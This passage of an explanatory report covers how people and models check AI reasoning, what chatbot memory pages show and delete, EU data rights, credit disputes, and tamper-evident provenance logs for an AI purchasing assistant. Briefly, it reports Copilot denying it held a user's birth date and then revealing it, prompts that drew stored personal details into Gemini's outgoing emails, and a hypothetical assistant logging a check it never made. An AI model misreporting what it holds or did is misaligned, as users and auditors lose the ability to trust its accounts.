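| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When explanations were sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. A missing reason raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, while the other two kinds of error each raised it by more than 50. People who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as for sound explanations.

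Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who reported an error tended to give lower ratings for both. Finding an error may reduce agreement, or people who already agree may look less carefully. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Wording also affected how often people reported errors: they did so in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, though their trust hardly changed. A language model that turns the purchasing network into a paragraph should therefore avoid words such as "clearly" and "definitely", even when it reports every entry correctly.

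These rates may not apply to purchasing. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. The difference between missing reasons and visible errors probably generalizes better than the exact figures.

If people do fail to notice most missing reasons, checking an explanation is worth much less than calculated earlier. When a check catches only a share d of the errors, the expected time lost is v + dps + (1 − d)pL. With p at 5% and d at 40%, this is about 194 minutes, compared with 19 for a perfect check. The employee would do slightly better to spend 180 minutes deciding alone, if that avoids the error.

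Designers can make some missing information visible. Doyle's network does this for the certificate, whose justification lists "certificate revoked" as a belief that must be OUT. The employee can see that entry and check whether the certificate has been revoked. The company could also give each type of decision a list of expected reasons, such as an inspection of the plant that makes the goods, and have the program point out any that are missing. This would catch the problem with the old plant only if whoever wrote the list had thought to include plant inspections.

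### How the layout affects checking

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether people find errors more easily in a graph than in ordinary text. They assigned each of 125 students to one of four layouts. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions to school mathematics problems was correct, and identified the faulty step in any they thought was wrong.

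| Layout | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The figures for locating the faulty step are the most informative, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the judgements, more than the average for any layout. The paper also gives the same test statistic for judgements, locations and times, which suggests a reporting mistake. Students' times did not differ significantly between any two layouts.

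The graph alone may not explain the improvement. All three interactive layouts also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised it and gave each quantity its own colour. The accuracy of people's judgements didn't differ significantly between the layouts, so a company might gain much of the benefit by improving ordinary text.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that adding structure to a language model's reasoning can also make it harder to check. They compared six formats with 50 participants. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in 7.7% of the sound examples. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound examples. The plan format was still the most popular overall, chosen by 26% of participants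 compared with 22% for plain steps.

People also misjudged which format helped them find mistakes. The format that divided a problem into smaller ones received the most votes for locating errors. People located 90.5% of errors with it, but they also raised false alarms at the highest rate, 20.8%.

The differences in false alarms could come from a few people. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so a gap of about 12 percentage points amounts to six people at most. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could apply what they had learned from one format to the next.

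Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was presented, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which also changed the text. This difference may explain why plain text did worst in one study and best in the other. Colours and summaries save the reader from searching for a number, but a separate plan gives the reader more text to check. Both results would fit the idea that an explanation helps when it reduces the work of checking, though neither study was designed to test this.

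We can't tell from either study how well people would check the purchasing network, where a belief may depend on a document outside the program. There is even less evidence about argument graphs. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether inspecting and correcting such arguments takes longer than working alone, and how easily people can find mistakes in them. TeachMe's trial showed that people can make useful corrections, but it had no comparison group without explanations.

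### How much can one person review?

At one minute per belief, checking a store of 10,000 would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. This estimate is optimistic because the students had everything they needed on the screen, while an auditor might have to request an inspection report and wait for it. Zhou and colleagues also limited each session to ten solutions because they expected attention to decline in a longer one, so their results don't show how well anyone would check the hundredth solution.

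A random sample can show roughly how common errors are. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random beliefs from a large store and finds nothing wrong. If the auditor never misses an error, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the beliefs are wrong. If the auditor catches only 39.4% of errors, the share of missing reasons that people caught in the study by Park and colleagues, the limit rises to about 2.5%. The company should measure how often its reviewers miss errors. It could do this by adding copies of old records with known faults to the sample, as long as no program can act on the copies.

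Sampling is a poor way to find a rare but important error. The auditor could instead start with beliefs that support many others, using the same forward queries that show which beliefs would lose support if a given one were wrong. A program can identify these beliefs from recorded justifications, but people reading ordinary text may not agree on where to look. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

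An auditor choosing which belief to check first should also consider how likely each one is to be wrong and how long it takes to check, as well as how many beliefs depend on it. Suppose 400 orders depend on an inspection agency's accreditation, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes 20 minutes to check. Another 5 orders depend on a new supplier's certificate, which has a 10% chance of being wrong and takes 2 minutes to check. The expected number of affected orders is 4 for the accreditation, or 0.2 per minute of checking, and 0.5 for the certificate, or 0.25 per minute. The auditor should therefore check the certificate first.

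This calculation should count only the orders that would lose all their support, since some may have a waiver. It also needs estimates of how likely each belief is to be wrong, and these may be little better than guesses. If nobody recorded that an order depends on a certificate, the certificate will look less important than it is. The auditor should therefore spend some of the time on a random sample, which doesn't depend on the recorded links.

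Park and colleagues suggest another way to choose, which is to examine the reasoning more closely when a person disagrees with the model's conclusion, but they haven't tested it. This method would leave out cases in which people agree with a wrong conclusion, and the results from Park and colleagues suggest that readers often miss errors in those cases.

### Having another model search first

A language model can read far more reasoning than a person can, so a company might use one to flag suspicious beliefs for the auditor. Park and colleagues gave their explanations to six models and found the same weakness they had found in people. The models detected 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details, but only 30–68% of missing reasons.

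The model's instructions made a large difference. The researchers tried a general request to find errors, a request that listed the types of error, and a request aimed at missing reasons. To see what the results could mean for an auditor, suppose a store contains 1,000 verdicts, 50 of which lack an important reason.

| Instruction | Missing reasons detected | False alarms on sound reasoning | Verdicts flagged | Real faults among them |
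|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% | about 206 | about 16 |
| Lists types of error | 79% | 20% | about 230 | about 40 |
| Asks for missing reasons | 90% | 50% | 520 | 45 |

With the list of error types, the auditor would read 230 verdicts instead of 1,000. At one minute each, the 230 would take about four hours. Five out of six flags would be false alarms, and about 10 faults would remain among the unflagged verdicts. The request aimed at missing reasons would catch about five more faults but add nearly five hours of reading. The auditor might still miss some real faults among the flagged verdicts.

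Asking the model again helps less than one might expect. In a separate test, Park and colleagues had a model check each explanation five times. It caught every contradiction each time, but noticed missing reasons in only 28.4% of checks. If its misses had been random, five checks would have found about 81% of the missing reasons, but they found 42%, so the model repeatedly missed the same ones. A human reviewer may not catch them either, since people also find missing reasons hard to detect. The auditor should therefore include some unflagged verdicts in the random sample and check them against the original documents, not just the recorded reasons.

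One mistaken flag can also spread through a chain of reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) examined a system that checks individual steps and then marks later steps that depend on a supposed error. Steps marked because of an earlier one accounted for 44.48% of its false alarms. In one case, the system rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers, because it had compared it with a related claim that meant something different. This led it to flag 18 steps in a row.

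The purchasing network could do the same if a model wrongly rejected the accreditation that 400 orders depend on. An auditor who received 400 separate warnings might reasonably think something had gone badly wrong. If the program instead showed one disputed belief with the 400 orders listed beneath it, the auditor could check the accreditation once and clear all the orders.

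## What can people see and correct of what machines believe about them?

Chatbots also store beliefs about the people who use them, such as where they live, what they eat and whether they are looking for a job. Often the user is the only person who will ever review these beliefs, and she can usually tell whether they are true without requesting any documents. What she can correct depends on how much of the chatbot's memory the company shows her and on what the chatbot does with a correction.

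### The memory pages of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

In November 2026, Google began giving users of its Gemini chatbot a page called Memory summary. According to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, Gemini generates a list of what it remembers when the user opens the page and sorts it into groups such as personal data, career and interests. The user can rewrite or delete any line, or type a request for Gemini to make the change. Google also keeps a dated history of these changes. Officially, the page is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country.

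Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes an earlier Gemini feature that let people enter instructions such as "Remember that I don't own a car." The new page also includes what Gemini has picked up from chats and connected apps, so it can contain statements the user has never seen.

Removing a statement doesn't delete the conversation it came from, according to TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*. Gemini may still draw on that conversation until the user deletes it separately. In TMS terms, the user has withdrawn a conclusion but left its support in place, so the program could reach the same conclusion again.

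In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) tested removing a single fact, that she had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it could still report that she had changed something about cats. Any record of changes helps a person find out when a belief changed, but it also preserves a hint of what they wanted removed.

ChatGPT has a similar summary. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or taken from sources it doesn't list individually. Users can type a correction or highlight the text that is wrong. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source.

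ChatGPT can also show part of the reason for an answer. A list called Sources, below a response that used personal information, may name the past chat, saved memory, file or e-mail that contributed. The user can open a source, delete some kinds, or mark one as irrelevant. This is a change from when the memory feature was first announced. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* told users then that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". But OpenAI cautions that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", and the list doesn't explain how the inputs led to the answer.

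Anthropic's chatbot Claude stores its memory as separate topics, according to the help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user can open, edit or delete a topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. When Claude refers to a past conversation in an answer, it links to that chat. The help page doesn't describe a similar link from a stored topic to the chat it came from.

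By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health or religion. If a user allows it to, a notice appears each time it saves something on one of these topics. That is a good time to challenge the belief, because the user still has the conversation in front of her and only one belief to check. Claude won't store some information even if she asks, including government identity numbers and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

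| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary in groups | A summary or, on some accounts, a list of saved memories | A list of topics |
| Link from an answer to its source | None that reviewers describe | Sometimes, under Sources | Yes, for past chats it refers to |
| History of changes | Yes, with dates | For saved memories, on some plans | None that the help page describes |
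| Effect of deleting a chat | Gemini can no longer draw on it | A saved memory from it may remain | Memories from it remain |

When a user deleted a chat, Claude's older memory rebuilt its summary within 24 hours and left out whatever came from that chat, which was closer to how a TMS works. In the new version, memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, so she can keep useful ones but must find and delete unwanted ones herself.

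None of the three pages fully shows why the machine believes something about the user. Gemini's history gives a date, and the links in ChatGPT and Claude appear with answers, so a user reading the list of beliefs has to guess where each one came from.

### Does the page show everything?

In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life. The answer didn't fully match the list of saved memories in her settings. She thought ChatGPT had probably searched her old conversations, while the list contained a smaller selection. The list was also a poor guide to how ChatGPT would behave. It contained several versions of her preference for being asked questions one at a time, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it.

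*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured how large such gaps are on free accounts with five chatbots in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details, and chose unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the chatbots to remember them. They then deleted the conversations but kept the stored memory, and looked for each detail on the memory page, in the answer to a general question ("What do you remember about me?") and in the answer to a specific question about that detail.

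The table converts their percentages into numbers of details. Copilot is Microsoft's chatbot, and Replika is a companion chatbot.

| Chatbot | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

Gemini's zero was measured before Memory summary was introduced, so it doesn't describe the present page. For ChatGPT, the page contained little more than half of the details that specific questions revealed. The general question, which companies suggest in their documentation, revealed fewer details than specific questions did on every chatbot.

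Claude's page and the specific questions each revealed 21 details, but the three methods together revealed 26, so the page and the questions each missed at least five. Specific questions can also get a false answer. Copilot denied having the user's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, then revealed it in response to a different kind of prompt.

Specific questions are also a weak way to review memory because the user must already suspect what the program has stored. Someone who doesn't remember mentioning a miscarriage to a chatbot has no reason to ask about it, but the chatbot can still use that belief. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini prompts designed to draw out stored details while it was writing e-mails. The e-mails it sent to outside recipients included the targeted detail 31.9% of the time, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation.

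The study used only two invented people, and companies often change their memory systems. It still shows that a memory page can look complete while leaving out much of what a chatbot can repeat.

### Does deletion work?

Jarin and colleagues next deleted the stored memories as well as the conversations, waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. ChatGPT had given the right detail in 35.0% of its answers while the stored memories were in place, and still did in 26.7% after they were deleted. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%. Replika still gave the right detail in 13.4% of its answers after the deletion.

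The pattern changed when the details had arrived in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this". Copilot's rate after deletion was then 1.9%, while Gemini's was 7.9%. Such a large difference on one chatbot suggests that something the researchers couldn't observe affected the result, such as how long the deletion took. OpenAI tells users that deletions can take time to spread through its systems and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A second test after a month would show whether the details were gone.

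A user can try the same check herself, but asking "do you still know that I have two cats?" in an ordinary chat puts the fact back into a saved conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they can use existing memories without creating new ones.

### Where the stored beliefs come from

Two audits traced ChatGPT's stored memories back to the messages that led to them, and both found that users had rarely asked for them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data donated by 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The data contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the users, and only 4% followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT had created over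 95% of the memories without such a request.

Both teams identified requests by searching for certain words, so they would have missed one like "from now on, call me Sam". They would have had to miss a great many to change the result. Both studied the older list of saved memories, which OpenAI has since supplemented with a summary that updates itself. People who review the list or the summary are mostly reading statements they never asked the program to keep.

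Dash and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each memory followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these ratings may be too low because the user had uploaded a file that the model couldn't see.

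Others are real errors of a familiar kind. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, though they might have been looking for a present.

The study's finding that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's own context is weaker than it sounds, because it is based on how many words in a memory also appear somewhere in the user's history. If a user writes "my son has asthma", the memory "user has asthma" would score well even though the message doesn't support it. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

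The history they used for the 84% and for the judge's ratings also included earlier memories. If ChatGPT wrongly stored that a user has asthma, and later stored that she avoids running because of her asthma, the first memory would count as support for the second. Neither would rest on outside evidence, as in the warehouse circle. To avoid this, an auditor would compare each memory only with what the user wrote or uploaded.

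A memory can also become inaccurate by lasting too long. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnoses. A user who reads such an entry a year later may not realise that ChatGPT supplied the diagnosis. She would see this if the page showed her original message and its date beside the entry.

### Memories that are outdated, misattributed or out of place

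Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes problems people meet in ordinary use. A chatbot can attribute one person's details to another. A parent who asks about a child's symptoms of ADHD, an attention disorder, might receive productivity advice for someone with attention difficulties weeks later. The same confusion can arise when two people share an account. The TechRadar reviewer found a milder form in his own summary, where Gemini had mixed up his interests with experiments he had run on it.

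Other memories were once true but are now out of date. In one of the article's examples, a user tells a chatbot that she is training for a marathon, then injures her knee and never mentions it. The chatbot keeps planning her meals as if she were still running. The methods for updating beliefs described earlier can't fix this, because they need new evidence and the chatbot has received none. A designer could give such a memory an expiry date, after which the chatbot would ask the user whether it is still true.

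A machine can also bring up a true and current memory where it isn't wanted. To keep his wife out of a holiday plan, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that they had separated. It then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about work. Deleting the memory would have put his wife back in the travel plans, so he needed a way to dispute the memory's relevance. He ended up using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life.

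Joshi proposed a better solution in 2025, letting users limit a memory to certain subjects so that a chatbot would use health information only for health questions. ChatGPT and Claude now offer part of this, since both can keep a project's memory separate from other conversations. But these boundaries depend more on how the companies divide their products than on the subjects a user wants to keep apart. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) notes that when Anthropic extended Claude's memory to Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, in August 2026, users who kept memory on in chat couldn't control it separately in Cowork.

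The user can object to these memories only if she notices their effect. Del Rosario's chatbot mentioned the divorce openly, but a chatbot that had stored someone's worries about money might recommend better-paid jobs over more suitable ones, and this would look like ordinary career advice. ChatGPT's Sources could reveal this if the relevant memory appears in the list.

### Rights to see and correct personal data

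People in the European Union also have legal rights over such beliefs, regardless of what a memory page offers. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to a copy of the data a company processes about her, normally within a month. If the company obtained the data from someone else, it must also give her any information it has about the source.

Participants in a study by Dash and colleagues used this right to get their ChatGPT histories. The files linked each memory to the message that had led to it, so the researchers could check where memories came from. A legal request can therefore give people information about a memory's source that a memory page leaves out, although they need some technical skill to find it in an export.

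Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. If she disputes the data's accuracy, Article 18 lets her demand that the company restrict use of the data while it checks, which is similar to marking a memory "needs verification". The company must also notify anyone it has sent the data to of a correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty covers copies of the data, but a recipient may already have drawn conclusions from them.

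These rights are easiest to apply to an entry in a list, but a chatbot can make a false statement about someone without having one. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but it included the correct number of children and his real home town.

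noyb argued that a notice warning users about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. ChatGPT had meanwhile gained the ability to search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. With no stored sentence to check, a harmless answer today doesn't prove that a differently worded question will get one tomorrow.

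### Rights to an explanation

Correcting the data may not be enough when a program has used them to make a decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

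The Court held that handing over a complex formula would not meet this standard, because the explanation has to be intelligible. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of what-if query an ATMS answers. Because the standard includes the word "actually", the explanation must also be faithful to this particular credit assessment, and a plausible account of how such assessments generally work would not be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

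This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It would cover many credit refusals, but probably not a restaurant recommendation based on a mistaken belief about someone's diet.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including ones in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or assessing creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU amended the timetable for those rules in 2026, so a person who wants to use the right should first check whether they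 already apply to the system.

Neither the right to an explanation nor the right to correction guarantees that the decision will change. An applicant who learns from an explanation that a lender used the wrong address can ask for a correction. But if the address is correct and she objects to how much weight the lender gives it, the GDPR's right to correction doesn't help her.

### Disputes over credit reports

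Credit reporting in the United States is a large-scale example of a right to correction. Three national agencies keep files on how people repay their debts, using information from lenders and other companies. Lenders use these files to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Federal law gives people the right to see their files and dispute what is in them.

A dispute usually takes this route:

1. The person tells the agency which item is wrong and may send documents.
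2. The agency passes the dispute to the furnisher that supplied the item.
3. The furnisher compares the item with its own records and confirms it, changes it or asks the agency to delete it.
4. The agency updates the file and reports the result, normally within 30 days of receiving the dispute. It must delete an item that nobody can verify.

If the furnisher confirms the item, the person can add a short statement of disagreement to the file. The disputed item stays.

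In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reported to Congress on a study of errors in credit reports. An assistant helped 1,001 people go through their reports from the three credit reporting agencies. Of these, 262 (26%) found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 206 (21%) had at least one report changed after a dispute. For 129 (13%), the change altered a credit score. About 5% of participants had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

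Almost four in five of the people who found a possible error got some change to their reports. This differs somewhat from the share of errors corrected, because an agency may delete a correct item when the furnisher doesn't reply, or fix one error and leave another. People who review their reports without help may also find fewer mistakes than the participants did.

In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute after the first study. Thirty-seven now accepted that the disputed information was right. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up the dispute.

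Some of these people may have been mistaken. But the procedure can also leave an error in place, because the furnisher checks the disputed item against the records that produced it. If a bank has recorded a stranger's debt under the wrong customer's name, its records will match the credit report, and the bank can confirm the mistake in good faith. An independent source, such as the signed loan agreement, would be a much better check.

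People's evidence didn't always reach the furnisher either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, found in 2012 that the credit agencies usually reduced a dispute to a standard code, sometimes with a short comment, and generally did not forward supporting documents. A bank might have received little more than a code for "not mine" even if the customer had enclosed proof that she had never banked there.

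Chatbot memories are easy for users to falsify. Gemini, for example, lets a user rewrite any line about herself, and no one else checks the change. That is reasonable for her taste in music or the number of cats she has. It would work poorly if a lender or employer began to rely on the same memory, because the user would have the most to gain from a false entry and could write it herself.

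## What must the record contain for an outside reviewer?

Suppose wiring in the supplier's goods starts a fire, and an insurer sends an investigator to the company six months after the order. She wants to know what the purchasing assistant believed when the employee signed, what evidence it had, and who or what changed its beliefs. She can't learn this from the network's current labels, because the TMS has since withdrawn the approval.

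### The fields of one entry

The issuer granted the certificate on 10 January. On 3 March the assistant checked the issuer's register, found no revocation and recorded that the certificate was valid. The issuer revoked the certificate on 5 March. The employee signed the order on 9 March, read the revocation notice on 12 March and entered it in the network that day.

The investigator needs the exact statement the assistant believed, including any version the system later withdrew. To judge the evidence, she needs the reasons for the statement and the source of each reason that came from outside the program. To establish responsibility, she needs to know whether a person, a rule or a language model made each change. She needs two dates for each change, when it happened in the world and when the system recorded it. The entry for "certificate valid" then has two versions.

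| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The certificate is valid | The certificate is valid |
| Label | IN | OUT |
| Reasons | The issuer granted it, and the register listed no revocation | The issuer revoked it |
| Source | The supplier's copy and the issuer's register | A notice on the issuer's website |
| Date in the world | 10 January | 5 March |
| Date of recording | 3 March | 12 March |
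| Author of the change | The assistant's reasoner | The employee entered the notice, and the TMS changed the label |

Database designers call the date of the revocation its valid time and the date it was recorded its transaction time. If the record had only the date of the revocation, the employee would seem to have signed despite a notice already in the network. If it had only the date of recording, the certificate would seem to have been good when the employee signed. With both dates, the investigator can see that the belief was false on 9 March but still had recorded support. She can then ask why nobody checked the register again before the order.

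PACMI, an agent memory by Wang and colleagues, already has several of these fields, including a log of each judgement that led to a change of state. But it gives each memory only one timestamp, so a designer would have to add the other date.

The record should also include the version of the approval policy in force at the time of the decision, because the company may have changed it since March. It should show what the employee saw, which may have been only a short answer.

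### Rebuilding an earlier state

A program can use such a record to rebuild the network as it was on 9 March:

1. Start with an empty network, or with a complete copy from an earlier date.
2. Apply every change recorded up to the chosen moment, in order.
3. Compute the labels under the rules in force at that moment.

In the result, "order may be placed" is IN. The investigator can run the procedure again with everything the company has since learned about 9 March. The network now includes the revocation, so without a waiver "order may be placed" is OUT. Comparing the two results separates the assistant's mistakes from the effects of information it had no way of getting.

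The log has to store what a language model wrote, as well as the question and the model's name. The same model can give a different answer to the same input, and the company may have replaced the model before the review.

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this kind of reconstruction is possible for groups of language-model agents. Its design, iCORE, keeps one graph of what the agents did and produced, another of the remaining work and who is responsible for it, and a map that links the two with evidence. The paper proves that if the log contains every permitted change and its effects, in order, a program can rebuild every earlier state except for details the designer has declared unimportant. Those details can include some timestamps, so a careless choice could remove the dates an investigator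 needs.

In iCORE, each evidence entry names its premises, the claim it supports and its issuer. The evidence counts only while it is current and only if the issuer has authority over the matter, so a waiver from a manager who had no power to grant one would not count. The first graph can also contain an action that had no valid support, such as an order placed without approval, but the program can't then enter the result as accepted work.

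The proof doesn't show that the rules for accepting evidence are any good. If the company's rules accept an inspection of the old plant, iCORE will rebuild the mistaken approval exactly.

### A common vocabulary for provenance

The investigator may have to combine records from the company, the issuer and the inspector, each with its own software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a common vocabulary for this purpose, called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing such as a document or, here, a stored belief. An activity happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility.

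| PROV term | Meaning | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The assistant's check produced "certificate valid" on 3 March |
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The signing on 9 March used "order may be placed" |
| Derivation | One entity affected the making of another | "Supplier approved" came from "certificate valid" and "inspection passed" |
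| Attribution | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The issuer is responsible for the notice |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another | The assistant acted for the purchasing department |
| Revision | A new entity is a revised version of an older one | A corrected inspection report replaced the first |
| Invalidation | An entity stops being available for use | The TMS withdrew "certificate valid" on 12 March |

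Invalidating an entity doesn't require erasing it. Moreau and Missier's example is a free-beer offer that expires at the end of happy hour, although the voucher may still exist. An invalidated entity can't be used again, so if the issuer restored the certificate, the company would have to create a new entity for the restored belief and link it to the old one. This keeps the two periods of belief separate.

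PROV can record both dates by using bundles. A bundle is a named set of provenance descriptions that has its own provenance. The employee's entry of 12 March could be a bundle with that date and the employee's name, while the description inside it gives 5 March as the date of the revocation. But PROV makes these dates optional, so a company could follow the standard and still leave out every date the investigator needs.

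PROV also has no relation for a belief that depends on the absence of another, so the designer has to record the search of the register as an activity and its empty result as an entity.

PROV also doesn't specify how to decide whether one entity derives from another. Moreau and Missier describe an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the assistant could open an inspection report but approve the supplier because its name is familiar. An entry saying the assistant used the report would be correct, but an entry saying the approval derived from it would be false, and software that only checks the format would accept both.

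Programs can check whether the history is consistent, which is the purpose of validation in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013). For example, every use of an entity must come before its invalidation. If only the certificate ended on 5 March but someone recorded that the belief ended then, the employee would appear to have used the belief four days after it ended. Validation would catch this mistake, but it would accept a false history whose dates are consistent.

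### Detecting later changes to the log

The investigator also has to know whether anyone rewrote the record after the fire. Software for an append-only log adds entries but never changes or removes them. Someone who controls the storage can still edit the file directly, so designers link the entries with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always produces the same string, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find a different text that also produces it.

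Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the register check of 3 March is entry 40, and a manager changes its date to 8 March to make the company look more careful. Entry 40's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating that stored hash changes entry 41's own hash, so the manager has to recompute every later entry too.

A manager who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate the hashes to match. The company should send the latest hash to someone outside at regular intervals. If the insurer received a hash on 10 March, the investigator can use it to detect any later change to the entries up to that point. Newer entries aren't protected until the company sends another hash. A hash can't be used to restore the original text, so the company also needs a separate copy.

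Hashes can't detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never logged. If the assistant recorded a register check it never made, the hash chain would still be intact. To find such problems, the investigator needs a second record that the assistant couldn't write to, such as the issuer's own log of visits to its register.

### Checking a belief before the system accepts it

Li and colleagues propose a record for language-model agents that a program can also use to stop a poorly supported belief from entering the store. Each belief has five parts:

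- its strength
- the uncertainty about it
- links to its evidence
- the reliability of its source
- its vulnerability to manipulation.

When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the stored beliefs. A component called the Cognitive Firewall checks the evidence and its origin, then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. The largest permitted change in a belief's strength is

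B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r),

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the belief, r measures how much the message relies on pressure such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η is a scale that the designer sets. If Q is below a minimum, the firewall doesn't accept the change at all.

In this example, η is 1 and u is 0.4. Another agent writes that the new plant's inspection went well and that the assistant must approve the supplier before noon. With Q at 0.3 and r at 0.8, this message can change the belief's strength by at most 0.036. A signed inspection report with Q at 0.9 and r at 0.1 can change it by 0.486.

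The formula could also limit the effect of a true warning, such as a genuine revocation notice telling customers to stop all orders immediately. With Q at 0.9 but r at 0.8, the notice could weaken the belief in the certificate by only 0.108. High uncertainty also reduces the permitted change, so good evidence has the least effect on the beliefs the system is least sure about. A company using this method should probably let a verified notice from the issuer bypass the limit.

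The design discards rejected changes but records the checks and the decision. The investigator would also need the rejected messages, because one of them may have been a warning that could have prevented the fire.

### Repeated claims that share one source

The assistant might find three reports that the new plant passed inspection: a news article, an e-mail from another customer and a summary by another agent. If all three repeat the supplier's press release, they are one piece of evidence, and a program that counts them separately will be too confident. For example, DF-QuAD combines three supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.5, into a strength of 0.875.

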